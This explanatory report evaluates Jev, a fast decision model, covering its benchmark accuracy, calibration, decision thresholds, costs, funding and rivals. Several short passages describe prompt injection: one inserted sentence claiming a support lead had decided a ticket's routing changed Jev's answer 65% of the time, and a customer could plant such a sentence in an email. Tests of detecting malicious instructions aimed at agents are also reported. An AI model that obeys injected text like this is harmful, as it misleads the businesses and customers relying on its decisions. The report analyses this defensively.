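A high score on this test suggests that Jev could replace those two models without changing many results, which is useful to a company that already trusts them and wants something faster. But the test measures how often Jev agrees with those models, not how often it is right. Suppose the reference answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are right 90% of the time, and Jev agrees with 90% of them. Jev could then be right anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time and get the same score. It is right every time if it disagrees only where the reference is wrong. If it disagrees only where the reference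 is right, it gets those 10% wrong and repeats the reference's mistakes on another 10%.

This method also can't show that Jev is better than the reference models, since every disagreement lowers its score.

### Tests against an answer key

Many of the independent studies report F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the model flags. With precision *P* and recall *R*,

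F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

| Test | Jev | Best rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-science annotation, 15 tasks | varies | best of 19 LLMs on each task | median 11.6 points of macro-F1 |
| ContractNLI, statements about contracts | 77.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 83.2% | 5.8 points |
| JudgeBench, choosing the better reply | not stated | GPT-6 Astra | 14.6 points |
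| Crash reports | F1 0.908 | Claude Fable 5.1, F1 0.967 | 0.059 |

The social-science result comes from a study by Ibrahim and Zaki, which *Typed Decision Models* summarizes. Jev was behind on 14 of the 15 tasks, and the median gap was 11.6 points. The comparison was harsh because Jev faced the best of the 19 LLMs on each task, and a company that has to pick one LLM in advance won't always pick the best one. A model as good as those LLMs would probably also have been behind on most tasks, but by a smaller margin.

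On ContractNLI, the contract test that Zhang, Chen and colleagues also used to measure latency, Jev scored 5.8 points lower than Gemini and made about a third more mistakes.

When Li, Miao and colleagues had models judge pairs of replies, Jev trailed GPT-6 Astra by more on harder comparisons. It was 1.3 points behind on RewardBench, which has many fairly clear cases, and 14.6 points behind on JudgeBench, where the judge often has to work through a problem in maths, logic or programming to see which reply is correct. It was 19.8 points behind on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the worse reply is presented more elaborately.

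The crash-report study is the most useful of the four for judging Jev at work, because it used a real archive and a carefully made answer key. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) had Jev read the accounts that Texas police officers write after road crashes. Jev screened 499,500 accounts and answered 27 questions about each of 195,857, such as whether a driver fell asleep or had a seizure. Human coders, who couldn't see Jev's answers, then made 2,416 judgements about what the accounts said. Claude Fable 5.1 did better than Jev on the same records, but the difference between Jev and a second frontier model was too small to distinguish from chance.

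Police forms also have boxes for many of these details, but officers often leave them blank. If the researchers had used only the boxes as the answer key, Jev would have appeared much less accurate than it was, because it often found details that officers had written down but not ticked.

### Why a perfect score can mean little

Some early studies reported that Jev matched much larger models, but most used questions so easy that nearly every strong model got them right. Deng and colleagues recorded 100 correct answers out of 100 for Jev, but these were 20 scientific choices repeated five times. Even if all 20 were independent, a model with an error rate of 14% would get them all right about one time in 20. In another study, Jev and its rivals all passed 63 checks out of 63, which is still consistent with an error rate of almost 5%.

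*TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, illustrates the same problem. Jev and Kev-0.8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, both sent every support ticket to the right queue, so that task can't show which model is better. Jev did better at judging whether the customer was angry, scoring 99.7% to Kev-0.8B's 79.7%.

### Stronger results from larger studies

The largest test of Jev's accuracy is *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, by Tobias Deußer and colleagues at Bonn and the Lamarr Institute. Besides the games described earlier, it covers 37 public datasets and 346,009 requests. The researchers wrote one template per dataset, tried it on 20 separate examples and then froze it, so they couldn't adjust the wording to improve the final scores.

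| Dataset | Task | Jev's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science questions | 99.3% |
| IMDB | Is a film review positive? | 96.5% |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation | 95.5% |
| CLINC150 | Route a request, 151 options | 89.5% |
| Banking77 | Route a banking query, 77 options | 79.7% |
| ANLI, hardest round | Does one text support another? | 67.7% |
| Emotion | Name the emotion in a short message | 58.5% |

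Flaws in the datasets explain some of the low scores. The Emotion labels come from hashtags and are unreliable, and many of the categories in Banking77 overlap. Other failures look more serious. Jev's F1 was only 0.204 at judging whether clauses in German consumer contracts were legally void.

Jev beat the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 27 of the 37 datasets and lost on nine. This is consistent with the gaps in the earlier studies, because Qwen answered in a single pass with no reasoning and is much weaker than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. *General Decision Models* also compared Jev with reasoning LLMs on a benchmark of 11,257 questions in English and Chinese. Jev got 78.4% right, slightly less than the researchers' own SII-Decision-27B, which got 79.2%. The researchers conclude that the best decision models match reasoning LLMs on such questions.

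Two studies in specialized fields were also favourable. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, Jev scored 73.2%, the highest of 12 models, although its chat rivals were mostly small or old. GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, scored 71.6% and overtook Jev when the researchers removed the control questions. In *Jev-IDS*, Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026) used Jev to spot attacks in network traffic records. With one labelled example per category, Jev had a precision of 0.941 and a recall of 0.790. At those rates, it would catch 79 out of 100 attacks and raise about five false alarms. It also caught 1.5 times as many unfamiliar attacks as GPT-5.6 Luna. However, the pilot used only 300 traffic records, and Jev did slightly worse with two examples per category than with one.

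Any of these models may have seen public benchmark questions in training, and TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's training data. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev did better on the calculation-heavy questions in MMLU, a well-known exam-style benchmark, than on the rest of it, while both open models did worse on those questions than on the rest. Jev's result is odd because TypeSafe warns that the model can't do arithmetic. The researchers' follow-up tests ruled out shallow memorization, but Jev may still have learned some of the questions together with their answers. This is less of a risk with the crash reports, because the human judgements didn't exist before the study.

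### How to measure calibration

Nobody can tell from a single answer whether a model is calibrated. Researchers therefore collect many answers, sort them into groups by stated probability, and compare the average probability in each group with the share that was right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |share rightᵦ − average probabilityᵦ|

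where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. Here is an example with 1,000 invented answers:

| Stated probability | Answers | Average stated | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.60 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.60–0.80 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 300 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 400 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
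| Total | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.78 | | 0.052 |

This imaginary model is right 78% of the time and has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.052. *General Decision Models* reports almost the same figures for Jev, 78.4% and 0.053, but Jev's errors may follow a different pattern.

A model can have a low ECE and still often be wrong. In the same study, the small open model Intern-Decision-2B had an ECE of 0.021, much better than Jev's, but it got only 56% of the questions right, and its probabilities reflected that.

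Averages can also hide large errors in opposite directions. *Typed Decision Models* describes a study in which Jev looked for signs of misbehaviour in the output of other AI systems. Its calibration error was 0.047 with all the benchmarks pooled, but the median for individual benchmarks was 0.168. Jev's probabilities were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, so the errors cancelled out when pooled. A company would use Jev on one kind of case, so the median is the relevant figure.

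### Good rankings, wrong levels

In the crash study, Jev gave an average probability of 4.8% that a feature was present, but the human coders found the features in 2.7% of cases. An analyst who added up Jev's probabilities over 100,000 answers would expect 4,800 positive cases, compared with about 2,700 at the human coders' rate.

Part of this comes from rounding. Jev gave probabilities in steps of 0.01, and in 2.4 million answers Rafe and Das never saw a zero. If something happens in one crash in 1,000, even the lowest possible answer, 0.01, is ten times too high.

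Much of the error is correctable. One standard method takes a sample with human labels and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, so that

logit(*p*′) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the model's probability and *p*′ is the corrected one. A perfectly calibrated model needs no correction, so *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. Jev's slope *b* was 1.63, which means its probabilities were too close to 0.5. With *a* at 0, that slope would turn 0.10 into 0.03 and 0.90 into 0.97. Recalibrating on the human labels reduced Jev's calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

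Only one of the two frontier chat models in the study was well calibrated without correction. Rafe and Das conclude that calibration varies from model to model, not between decision models and chat models as groups. This weakens TypeSafe's pitch that chat training ruins calibration and its own method repairs it. Ibrahim and Zaki's results were a little more favorable to Jev. It was better calibrated than all but the top three LLMs, though some cheap LLMs did better than Jev after a one-number correction.

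Deußer and colleagues found that Jev's Choice probabilities were well calibrated, but its yes-or-no answers often needed a cut-off other than the obvious 0.5. On a test for malicious instructions hidden in text, Jev raised no false alarms but caught only half of the attacks. Its AUC was 0.982. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent text, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Jev had therefore ranked the attacks almost perfectly but scored many of them below the cut-off. On a test for unfair clauses in terms of service, the researchers used 1,000 separate examples to choose new cut-offs, which raised F1 (over all the clause types together) from 0.50 to 0.75 without changing Jev's probabilities.

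For some problems, Jev's probabilities don't rank the cases well enough for correction to help. Tech Trenches reports a test with 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle that asks whether a long list of conditions can all hold at once. Jev answered yes to every puzzle. Its average probability differed by less than 0.03 between sets where no puzzle had a solution and sets where every puzzle did.

### Do related answers fit together?

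If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, it must have a 30% chance of being false. Calibration tests don't check whether a model's probabilities add up this way, because they ask each question in only one form. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. For each label, they asked Jev separately whether it was right and whether it was not right.

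The probabilities Jev gives for a statement and its opposite should add up to 1. They missed by 0.064 on average, about five times as much as random variation between identical requests could explain. Qwen3.8-27B did worse, missing by 0.293 when the researchers read its token probabilities and by 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities. In 32 of 480 pairs, Jev's two probabilities fell on the same side of 0.5, so a program with a 0.5 threshold would have accepted both statements or rejected both.

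Jev also tended to answer yes too readily. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one label is correct.

A developer can avoid this fault by asking one Choice question, since its probabilities are made to add up to 1, but that doesn't guarantee better calibration. In a study that simulated how groups of people would answer surveys and experiments, separate yes-or-no questions with rescaled answers were much better calibrated than a Choice. The inconsistencies matter most near the threshold, and Jev's were concentrated in the cases where its answers were uncertain.

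### The name of an option can outweigh its meaning

Each option in a Choice has a name and can have a description. In *Typed Decision Models*, Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the two conflict by swapping the names "yes" and "no" while leaving the descriptions in place. This is like a form on which you tick "no" if the customer is asking for a refund and "yes" if not.

A careful reader would follow the descriptions, but Jev's AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.581, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Every reply was still in a valid format, so the program receiving it would not have detected a problem.

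Few developers would write options whose names and descriptions conflict this badly, but milder conflicts are easy to create by accident. For example, a safety check might have an option called "pass" that is described as passing a case to a person. Using neutral names, or names that match their descriptions, is a simple precaution.

Text inside the state can mislead Jev too. Tech Trenches describes tests that added one sentence to the state, claiming that a support lead had already decided where a ticket should go. The sentence changed Jev's answer 65% of the time. Jev's confidence fell only from 1.00 to 0.62. A customer who learned this could put such a sentence in an email.

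### When should software act on its own?

Jev can supply a probability, but the right threshold depends on what mistakes and checks cost. Suppose an answer is right with probability *p*, a wrong automatic action costs *L*, and a human check costs *C* and always finds the right answer. Acting automatically then costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, so the software should act when this is less than *C*, or

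*p* > 1 − *C* / *L*

If sending a ticket to the wrong team costs $10 in wasted time and a check costs $1, the threshold is 0.90. If a mistaken refund costs the company $100, the threshold is 0.99. If a mistake costs less than the check, the software should always act without checking.

The formula works only if *p* is calibrated for the task. Chung and colleagues looked at the answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 0.90. These covered about 47% of the questions on each of two benchmarks, but 1.8% of them were wrong on ToMATO and 34.9% on SimpleToM. With the ticket costs above, acting on these answers would cost an average of $0.18 each on ToMATO and $3.49 on SimpleToM, compared with $1 for a check. The 0.90 threshold would therefore save money on ToMATO but waste it on SimpleToM, and users couldn't tell this from Jev's output.

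The developer therefore needs a labelled sample from the actual task. On 1,105 cases about malicious instructions aimed at AI agents, one engineer found that a probability threshold of 0.90 covered 41% of the cases with no mistakes. Having no mistakes in about 454 answers suggests an error rate below 0.7% on similar cases.

Accuracy is a poor check for rare events. If a feature is present in 2.7% of crash reports, a program that never flags it is right 97.3% of the time but finds none of the cases. Rafe and Das instead calculated what share of the flagged reports a person would have to read for 90% of the remaining flags to be right. That share was 0.8% for all the features together, but as high as 72% for individual features.

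Jev's separate confidence figure is a poor basis for a threshold, because it isn't clear how TypeSafe calculates it. According to Deußer and colleagues, the documentation gives the confidence for a question with *K* options as (*K* × *p* − 1) / (*K* − 1), where *p* is the highest probability. With two options, a confidence of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of 0.95. For the support ticket in TypeSafe's introductory example, the formula gives 0.76, but Jev reported 0.596, which is closer to the entropy measure described earlier. TypeSafe may have changed the calculation between versions, which is a good reason to use the probability itself.

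Most of the studies that name a version tested Jev 1.13. TypeSafe has since released 1.14.0, which it describes as improved. A threshold chosen for one version may be wrong for the next, so developers should recheck it when they upgrade.

### Does a second opinion help?

Uncertain cases can go to a stronger model instead of a person. In the judging test by Li, Miao and colleagues, Jev and GPT-6 Astra together scored 92.5, compared with 93.1 for Astra alone, and cost 57% as much. The researchers had fixed the threshold beforehand, so they couldn't have chosen it to improve the result.

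Rao and Callison-Burch had much less success with grading against lists of criteria. In their simulation, escalation gained at most 1.5 points on average over the best single judge. One reason was that Jev's confidence was only slightly better than chance at identifying its mistakes on the harder grading tasks. The other was that the stronger models tended to make the same mistakes. On the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident in each of these tasks, the LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts.

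The improvement from escalation is roughly

share escalated × (Jev's error rate on those cases − the stronger model's error rate)

If 30% of cases go to a stronger model that cuts the error rate on them from 25% to 10%, overall accuracy rises by 4.5 percentage points. If the stronger model makes most of the same mistakes and cuts the rate only to 23%, the gain is 0.6 points. The stronger model can't correct the fast model's confident mistakes, because it never receives those cases.

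Jev may not be the best first stage either. Tang and Zheng found only one study that compared it with a cheap chat model in that role. Jev did better on the researchers' own benchmark, but it cost more and was no more accurate on an outside one.

### Scores without reasons

Willison is uneasy about Jev because it can't explain its answers, such as why it marked a message as spam. Better accuracy wouldn't fix this. He hopes nobody will use it to rank job applicants, because a single number could hide any amount of bias. As an experiment, he had Jev score each city in the San Francisco Bay Area on the question "Good city?". Cupertino, the wealthy home of Apple, ranked highest, and East Palo Alto, which has long been poorer than its neighbours, ranked lowest.

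This doesn't prove much by itself, since "good" could refer to schools, crime or house prices. That ambiguity is also the problem with Jev's answer, which doesn't show which meaning Jev used.

Chat models can at least offer reasons, though Willison points out that nobody can be sure the reasons are accurate or useful. He suggests experimenting, which Jev's low price makes easy. An employer could take 10,000 applications, change only the applicant's name in each, and compare the scores for each pair. At 500 tokens per request, the 20,000 requests would cost $0.42. Deußer and colleagues ran their whole evaluation for less than $10.

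A test like this is better evidence than a chat model's account of its own fairness, but it finds only the biases that somebody thought to test for. An employer might test for bias based on names and miss that Jev marks people down for a gap in employment or a particular postcode. A rejected applicant who asked why would still get only a number.

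## What did the $40 million pay for, and what can the company earn at its prices?

The $40 million probably paid mainly for salaries and computing, and TypeSafe had nothing to sell until September 2026. At its list price, a trillion tokens bring in $42,000, so the company would have to sell about 950 trillion tokens to take in $40 million.

### What did the investors buy?

DCVC doesn't appear to have published its reasons for backing TypeSafe, and TypeSafe hasn't said how it planned to spend the money. DCVC has explained its interest in Callosum, a startup that coordinates many AI models running on different kinds of hardware. Its post quotes Callosum's Akarca, who suggests that 10 or 20 models with different abilities, costs and speeds might solve a problem with a fraction of the parameters. A fast, cheap model like Jev would suit such a system, so DCVC may have backed TypeSafe for similar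 reasons, but this is only a guess.

The investors had little commercial evidence. Under30CEO's *AI Startup Funding* notes that the launch included no revenue figures or customer list, and concludes that investors "funded a claim about how the software should be shaped". The founders' records probably mattered too. Newcomer's *Startups Work to Impress on X as VCs Look for Buzz* cites Almeida's years at OpenAI and Google as one reason Jev drew attention.

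DCVC probably invested at least six months before the announcement, because its jobs board has a TypeSafe AI advert, *Platform Engineer* (2026), dated 10 March. However, the board could have imported the advert after that date. In the advert, TypeSafe calls itself a "frontier model lab" and compares the technology it hopes to create with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If investors heard the same pitch, they were funding a much more ambitious goal than sorting support tickets.

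If TypeSafe employed 20 people for two years, at $400,000 each per year including overheads, it would spend $16 million and have $24 million of the $40 million left for computing. At $2.50 an hour for a data-centre chip, that would rent about 550 chips continuously for two years. These figures are assumptions, not TypeSafe's accounts, but they suggest that the company could afford serious research and still had good reason to start from an openly available model, as some observers suspect it did.

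TypeSafe hasn't published the valuation at which it sold the seed shares. A figure of about $200 million, attributed to Forbes, is hard to confirm, but it fits Newcomer's description of October's $7.5 billion valuation as a 40-fold jump, which implies a seed valuation of about $190 million. The stake that investors bought depends on whether the $200 million included their money:

- If it did, they bought 40 / 200 = 20% of the company.
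- If it didn't, the company was worth $240 million after the investment, and they bought 40 / 240 = 16.7%.

Most seed rounds raise a few million dollars, so TypeSafe's was very large, though less unusual among AI startups with expensive research to do. Under30CEO compares it with the $41 million seed round announced the same week by Noetive, which is building AI models of factories and warehouses. DCVC also led an $80 million seed round for Proxima, which works on protein interactions, and joined a $100 million one for Callosum. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Sail Research, which runs AI models for long automated tasks, had raised $80 million at a $450 million valuation, though the $80 million combined a seed round with a later one. These examples all come from the top of the market, because small rounds rarely make the news.

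### What does a decision cost?

Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and its output is free. According to the launch post, LLMs cost between $0.20 and $10 per million input tokens and about five times as much for output. Jev's input is about 5 to 238 times cheaper.

Goldstuck, in *Signpost*, compares Jev with GPT-5.6 Sol, which he lists at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. (Latent Space gave $5 and $30, so OpenAI may have cut the price.) At Goldstuck's prices, Jev is about 95 times cheaper on input. The total saving also depends on how much the other model writes. If a request has *n* input tokens and the LLM writes *m* output tokens, the LLM costs

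(*n* × input price + *m* × output price) / (*n* × $0.042)

times as much as Jev, with all prices per million tokens. A thousand requests of 1,000 input tokens each cost $0.042 with Jev. With Sol, or with an LLM at the bottom of TypeSafe's price range, they would cost:

| Output tokens per request | Cheapest LLM | Compared with Jev | GPT-5.6 Sol | Compared with Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0.22 | 5 times | $4.40 | 105 times |
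| 200 | $0.40 | 10 times | $8.00 | 190 times |
| 734 | $0.93 | 22 times | $18.68 | 445 times |

The last row is there because TypeSafe's headline claim is that Jev costs 444.6 times less than LLMs. A model priced like Sol could produce that ratio only if it wrote hundreds of tokens for each decision. 龙, in *速度快193倍、成本低444倍*, notes that TypeSafe expects the figure to be at the higher end of what users will see. TypeSafe also acknowledges that its staff designed the tests and may have introduced some bias.

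In the Pong test, Jev made 47 decisions in 12 seconds, or 14,100 an hour. If each request contained 300 tokens, enough for the positions, the instructions and the three moves, an hour of Pong would use 4.2 million tokens and cost only 18 cents. A Minecraft demonstration cost about one cent for two minutes, according to CzechCrunch's *Nový hit ve světě AI*. That is 30 cents an hour, so the estimate for Pong is at least plausible. Games with longer descriptions cost more. Doom, for example, costs about $7 an hour.

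If Sol read the same 300 tokens and wrote 20, each of its moves would cost about 127 times as much as one of Jev's. But at 3.5 seconds per move, Sol would make about 1,030 moves in an hour, for $1.65. Jev makes almost 14 times as many moves in that time, so an hour of Pong with Sol would cost only about 9 times as much as an hour with Jev.

### How much money do a trillion tokens bring in?

Andreessen Horowitz, which led TypeSafe's October round, reported that Jev processed a trillion tokens in its first three days. At list price, those tokens would bring in $42,000. A year of use at that rate would bring in $5.1 million, less than the $8 million a year assumed above for staff. To take in $40 million, TypeSafe would have to process about 950 trillion tokens, which would take nearly eight years at the launch rate.

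Actual income was probably lower, since 龙 reports that each new user received a $5 credit, worth about 120 million tokens. If 8,400 people used up their credits, they would consume a trillion tokens without paying anything. The credit makes early usage a poor guide to revenue, although it may not have applied during the first few days, when TypeSafe was admitting people from a waiting list.

A paying customer can also bring in very little. Jack & Jill, a recruitment marketplace, uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each job and sends the best 2,000 to a second model. AI Engineer relays TypeSafe's figures for the first step: replacing Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with Jev cut the token cost per 1,000 candidates from about 76 cents to 9. TypeSafe therefore earns about 54 cents per job. Before switching, Jack & Jill tested both models on the same candidates for 150 jobs. Jev's shortlists kept 94.6%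 of the people whom hiring managers later asked to meet, compared with 93.9% for Gemini's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (This is close to the use that Willison hoped nobody would make of Jev.)

In October, TypeSafe AI announced that it had saved customers "millions of dollars". If those customers saved the same percentage as Jack & Jill, they paid TypeSafe only about $135,000 for every million dollars they saved. A larger percentage saving would mean less revenue for each million saved.

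### When do cheaper decisions bring in more money?

Jev is named after the Jevons argument that greater efficiency raises total use. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI前研究员创办TypeSafe AI，推出非大语言模型Jev，速度提升200倍* (2026) describes Almeida's version, in which cheap intelligence goes mainly into huge numbers of tiny real-time decisions rather than a few giant applications.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) makes a more cautious argument, which requires only that some kinds of checking become cheap enough for organisations to start using them in new places. A company that once had a person review a sample afterwards might then check every step of an automated process as it happens. The paper doesn't treat TypeSafe's cost figures as independent evidence that all evaluation will become a hundred times cheaper.

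More use doesn't necessarily mean more revenue. Revenue is price times quantity, so if TypeSafe halves its price, customers have to use more than twice as many tokens for revenue to grow. Profit is harder to maintain. With a serving cost of *c* per million tokens, the profit before salaries and research is

(price − *c*) × millions of tokens

Suppose the serving cost *c* is $0.015 per million tokens. At the current price, TypeSafe would keep $0.027 per million tokens. At half the price, it would keep $0.006, and usage would have to grow 4.5 times to bring in the same total. If TypeSafe also halved its serving cost, usage would only have to double. Price cuts are therefore much easier to afford when they come from greater efficiency than when a competitor forces them.

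TypeSafe can grow for some time by taking work from LLMs, even if the market as a whole shrinks. Jack & Jill's token bill fell by 88%, so total spending on that task would recover only if usage grew more than eightfold. But the money used to go to Google, so whatever Jack & Jill now pays TypeSafe is new revenue.

Jev's per-token billing limits what TypeSafe earns from extra questions about the same material. In the earlier example of a 2,000-token document, a request with one 50-token question has 2,050 tokens and a request with ten has 2,500, so the customer gets ten times as many decisions for 22% more money. Adding dozens of small checks to the same material, as Almeida hopes developers will, could transform their software without adding much to TypeSafe's income. The company earns more from new material, or from games and AI agents whose situation keeps changing and has to be described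 again for every decision.

### Is TypeSafe selling below cost?

In the launch post, Almeida wrote that the company could not prove its price "isn't subsidized" and that it would only become clear over time whether the price was sustainable. He expected the price to fall.

Measurements of other models suggest that the price could cover the cost of computing. The hardware in the *JevSpawn* study processed roughly 30,000 input tokens a second, which would earn $4.54 an hour at Jev's price. If the hardware cost $2.50 an hour to rent, it would need to be busy at least 55% of the time to cover the rent. But this estimate leaves out a lot. TypeSafe says that Jev isn't a small model, and a larger model would run more slowly or need more chips. Demand also varies over the day, so some hardware sits idle at night. Revenue also has to cover staff and the training of new models.

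The capacity shortage in September doesn't show whether TypeSafe was making money on its requests. CzechCrunch reports that servers collapsed under the demand soon after launch, and TypeSafe had to pause sign-ups. A company that loses money on every request has a reason to turn users away, but a profitable one can also lack capacity when 100,000 people arrive in a week. A trillion tokens in three days averages 3.9 million a second, which would take about 130 machines like the one in *JevSpawn* running continuously. Peaks would have needed several times as many. TypeSafe reopened sign-ups after five days, which suggests that it could obtain more hardware, but it may still have lost money on the extra requests.

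### When is the cheapest answer a bad bargain?

Jev costs less than most chat models in published comparisons, but the saving is usually far smaller than 444.6 times. 虎嗅网 reports a saving of 10 to 20 times over Gemini for sorting email, and Jack & Jill's saving was about 8 times. In the first-stage comparison mentioned earlier, Jev cost more than a cheap chat model.

Jev isn't always the cheapest decision model either. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested whether decision models could replace LLMs as judges of other models' answers. The researchers ran a pilot of 100 requests and projected that the full set of about 38,000 would cost $2.60 with Jev 1.14 and $2.28 with Microsoft-Decision-1, making Jev 14% more expensive. Cloudflare's Clef-omni would have cost $9.60, which was over their limit. Two other models were free but accepted only 1,000 requests a day, so the full test would have taken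 more than five weeks. Saving 32 cents on 38,000 judgements won't matter to most customers, who would do better to choose on accuracy.

The same is often true when the alternative is an expensive LLM. Switching to a cheaper model saves money only if

extra error rate × cost of an error < saving per decision

For a 500-token support ticket, GPT-5.6 Sol would cost about $0.0024 if it wrote 20 tokens, and Jev would cost $0.00002, a saving of slightly less than a quarter of a cent. If a mistake costs $10, as in the earlier example, that saving disappears once Jev makes one more mistake than Sol in every 4,200 tickets. On the harder tests described earlier, Jev trailed the best chat models by about 6 points or more. A 6-point gap would cost 60 cents per ticket, about 250 times the saving. Jev's low price is therefore most valuable for decisions where it is as accurate as the alternative, where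 mistakes cost little, or where the volume is so large that nobody would pay for an LLM.

*TypedBench* shows that users can also lose money by relying too much on Jev's probabilities. The researchers assigned costs to mistakes, such as 20 units for missing a phishing email and 1 for a false alarm. They then compared two rules, accepting Jev's most probable answer or using its probabilities to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. With good probabilities, the second rule should be cheaper on average. These were the costs per 10,000 decisions:

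| Task | Most probable answer | Lowest expected cost | 95% interval for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 3,200 | 4,820 | −820 to 3,740 |
| One question about support tickets | 1,080 | 2,300 | 940 to 1,500 |

On the phishing emails, the second rule did barely better than flagging every email, which would have cost 4,860 units. The increase in cost could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. A test on 3,000 new emails gave a similar increase of 1,540 units, but nearly all of it came from one email template. The result for the support tickets is clearer. If each unit were a dollar, using Jev's probabilities in this way would have added $1,220 to the cost of mistakes. At 500 tokens per decision, the 10,000 decisions would have cost 21 cents.

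### The October repricing

TypeSafe announced its $870 million round on 9 October, less than four weeks after the launch. If the $7.5 billion valuation included the new money, the existing shares were worth $6.63 billion, about 33 times a seed valuation of $200 million, and the seed investors' $40 million had become roughly $1.3 billion on paper. Newcomer credits much of the new interest to the launch video, which drew 36 million views. It also describes TypeSafe as having no revenue, and the company doesn't seem to have published a revenue figure since. Understanding AI reports that Almeida claimed a quarter of the Fortune 500 as users on 1 October. In the funding announcement eight days later, TypeSafe claimed a third, or about 40 more companies. The increase may be real, but TypeSafe hasn't explained whether a company must sign a contract to count as a user or whether one engineer trying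 the model is enough. Infobae's *Una startup de IA que ni cumple un mes alcanzó una valuación* (2026) notes that TypeSafe didn't name the companies and that its growth claims rest on its own reports.

The higher price shows that other investors badly wanted shares, even though *Jev, an AI for making quick decisions, has been a viral hit* (Shao, 2026) had reported the day before that OpenAI was close behind with a rival. It doesn't show that TypeSafe can make money. To reach annual sales of $750 million, a tenth of its valuation, the company would have to process about 18 quadrillion tokens a year at its current price, nearly 150 times the launch rate. The valuation is also weak evidence that the seed investors judged well. They may have had good reasons to expect demand for a model like Jev, but they could hardly have known that a video would reach tens of millions of people. A fair assessment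 of their decision would also count the other large seed rounds that investors made on similar evidence, including those whose products nobody wanted.

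## Could competitors build the same thing?

Developers copied Jev's interface within a week of its release. By November, several rival models had beaten Jev on some tests, though it kept a clear lead on others. Most parts of the interface were years old, so TypeSafe probably wasn't the only company that could build it. The seed investors may have been paying for a better-trained model, a more efficient service and a head start with customers, which are harder for outsiders to judge than the interface.

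### Older methods that do parts of the job

*Typed Decision Models* traces Jev's interface to several earlier lines of research. The closest is the label-probability readout, which GPT-3's developers popularized in 2020. A year later, Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze published a method that treats classification as filling in a blank. For example, a program might add "It was ___" to a film review and compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". Researchers usually chose these words in advance for each task, whereas a developer using Jev lists the options in every request and can describe each one.

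Zero-shot classifiers also accept new labels at request time. One common kind, which dates from 2019, uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. To sort a support ticket, the program pairs it with sentences such as "This message is about billing" and picks the sentence that scores highest for following from the ticket. The models are often small enough to run cheaply. Jev adds scales and lets a developer ask many different questions about the same text in one request.

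Search engines use yes/no rerankers. A fast search first finds perhaps 100 documents. The reranker then reads each one together with the query and compares the probabilities of "true" and "false", as the model monoT5 did in 2020. This is a Noul whose question is always whether the document is relevant. Jev can also rerank search results, and Willison has experimented with using it this way, but it accepts any other question and longer lists of answers.

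Constrained decoding, one way to provide structured output, guarantees a valid answer by blocking every token that would break the required format. Jev gives the same guarantee without generating any tokens. It also returns a probability for each option, while constrained decoding normally returns only the chosen option.

Passing uncertain cases to a stronger model or a person is older still. In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow published an analysis of the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer. FrugalGPT, published in 2024, applied the idea to language models by trying cheap ones first and moving to expensive ones when necessary. Jev provides a cheap first stage that outputs a probability, so the developer doesn't have to extract one from a chat model.

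Before Jev, a developer who wanted the same features had to choose a model, host it, write code to read its probabilities, and correct its biases. TypeSafe sold all of this as one service. That can be a good business even if none of the parts is new, but it offers little protection from companies that already run language models and have engineers who know the same research.

### Does the interface itself improve accuracy?

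TypeSafe would have a stronger advantage if a decision interface made a model more accurate. Researchers can test this by training two versions of one language model on the same data and changing only how the software gets the answer. Few early studies did this. Of the 27 papers in *Typed Decision Models* that evaluated a model, 21 did not compare it with the label probabilities of an ordinary language model. Any accuracy gain in those papers could have come from the model rather than the interface.

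Ren and colleagues made one of the closest comparisons. They trained the open model Qwen3-4B to screen phone calls for scams. One version learned to write its answer, and the researchers then read its probabilities for the answer labels. They trained the other version directly as a decision model. The AUC figures show how well each version ranked scam calls above innocent ones:

| Version | AUC |
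|---|---|
| Trained to write, then read through label probabilities | 0.950 |
| Decision model, one training run | 0.972 |
| Decision model, three training runs combined | 0.974 |

Given pairs of one scam call and one innocent call, the decision model put about two more per hundred in the right order than the other model did, but the difference (0.974 versus 0.950) was not statistically significant. After a one-number correction, the two single models had the same calibration error, 0.050. The decision model may have a small advantage, but the study doesn't establish one.

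Yu and Yao kept the model's ordinary output layer when they built Visual Jev. They compared it with a new layer designed for decisions, using the same base model, data and training budget, and both averaged 0.761 across the tasks. Another special layer, with a fixed number of answer slots, did much worse on questions with eight options after training on questions with at most four.

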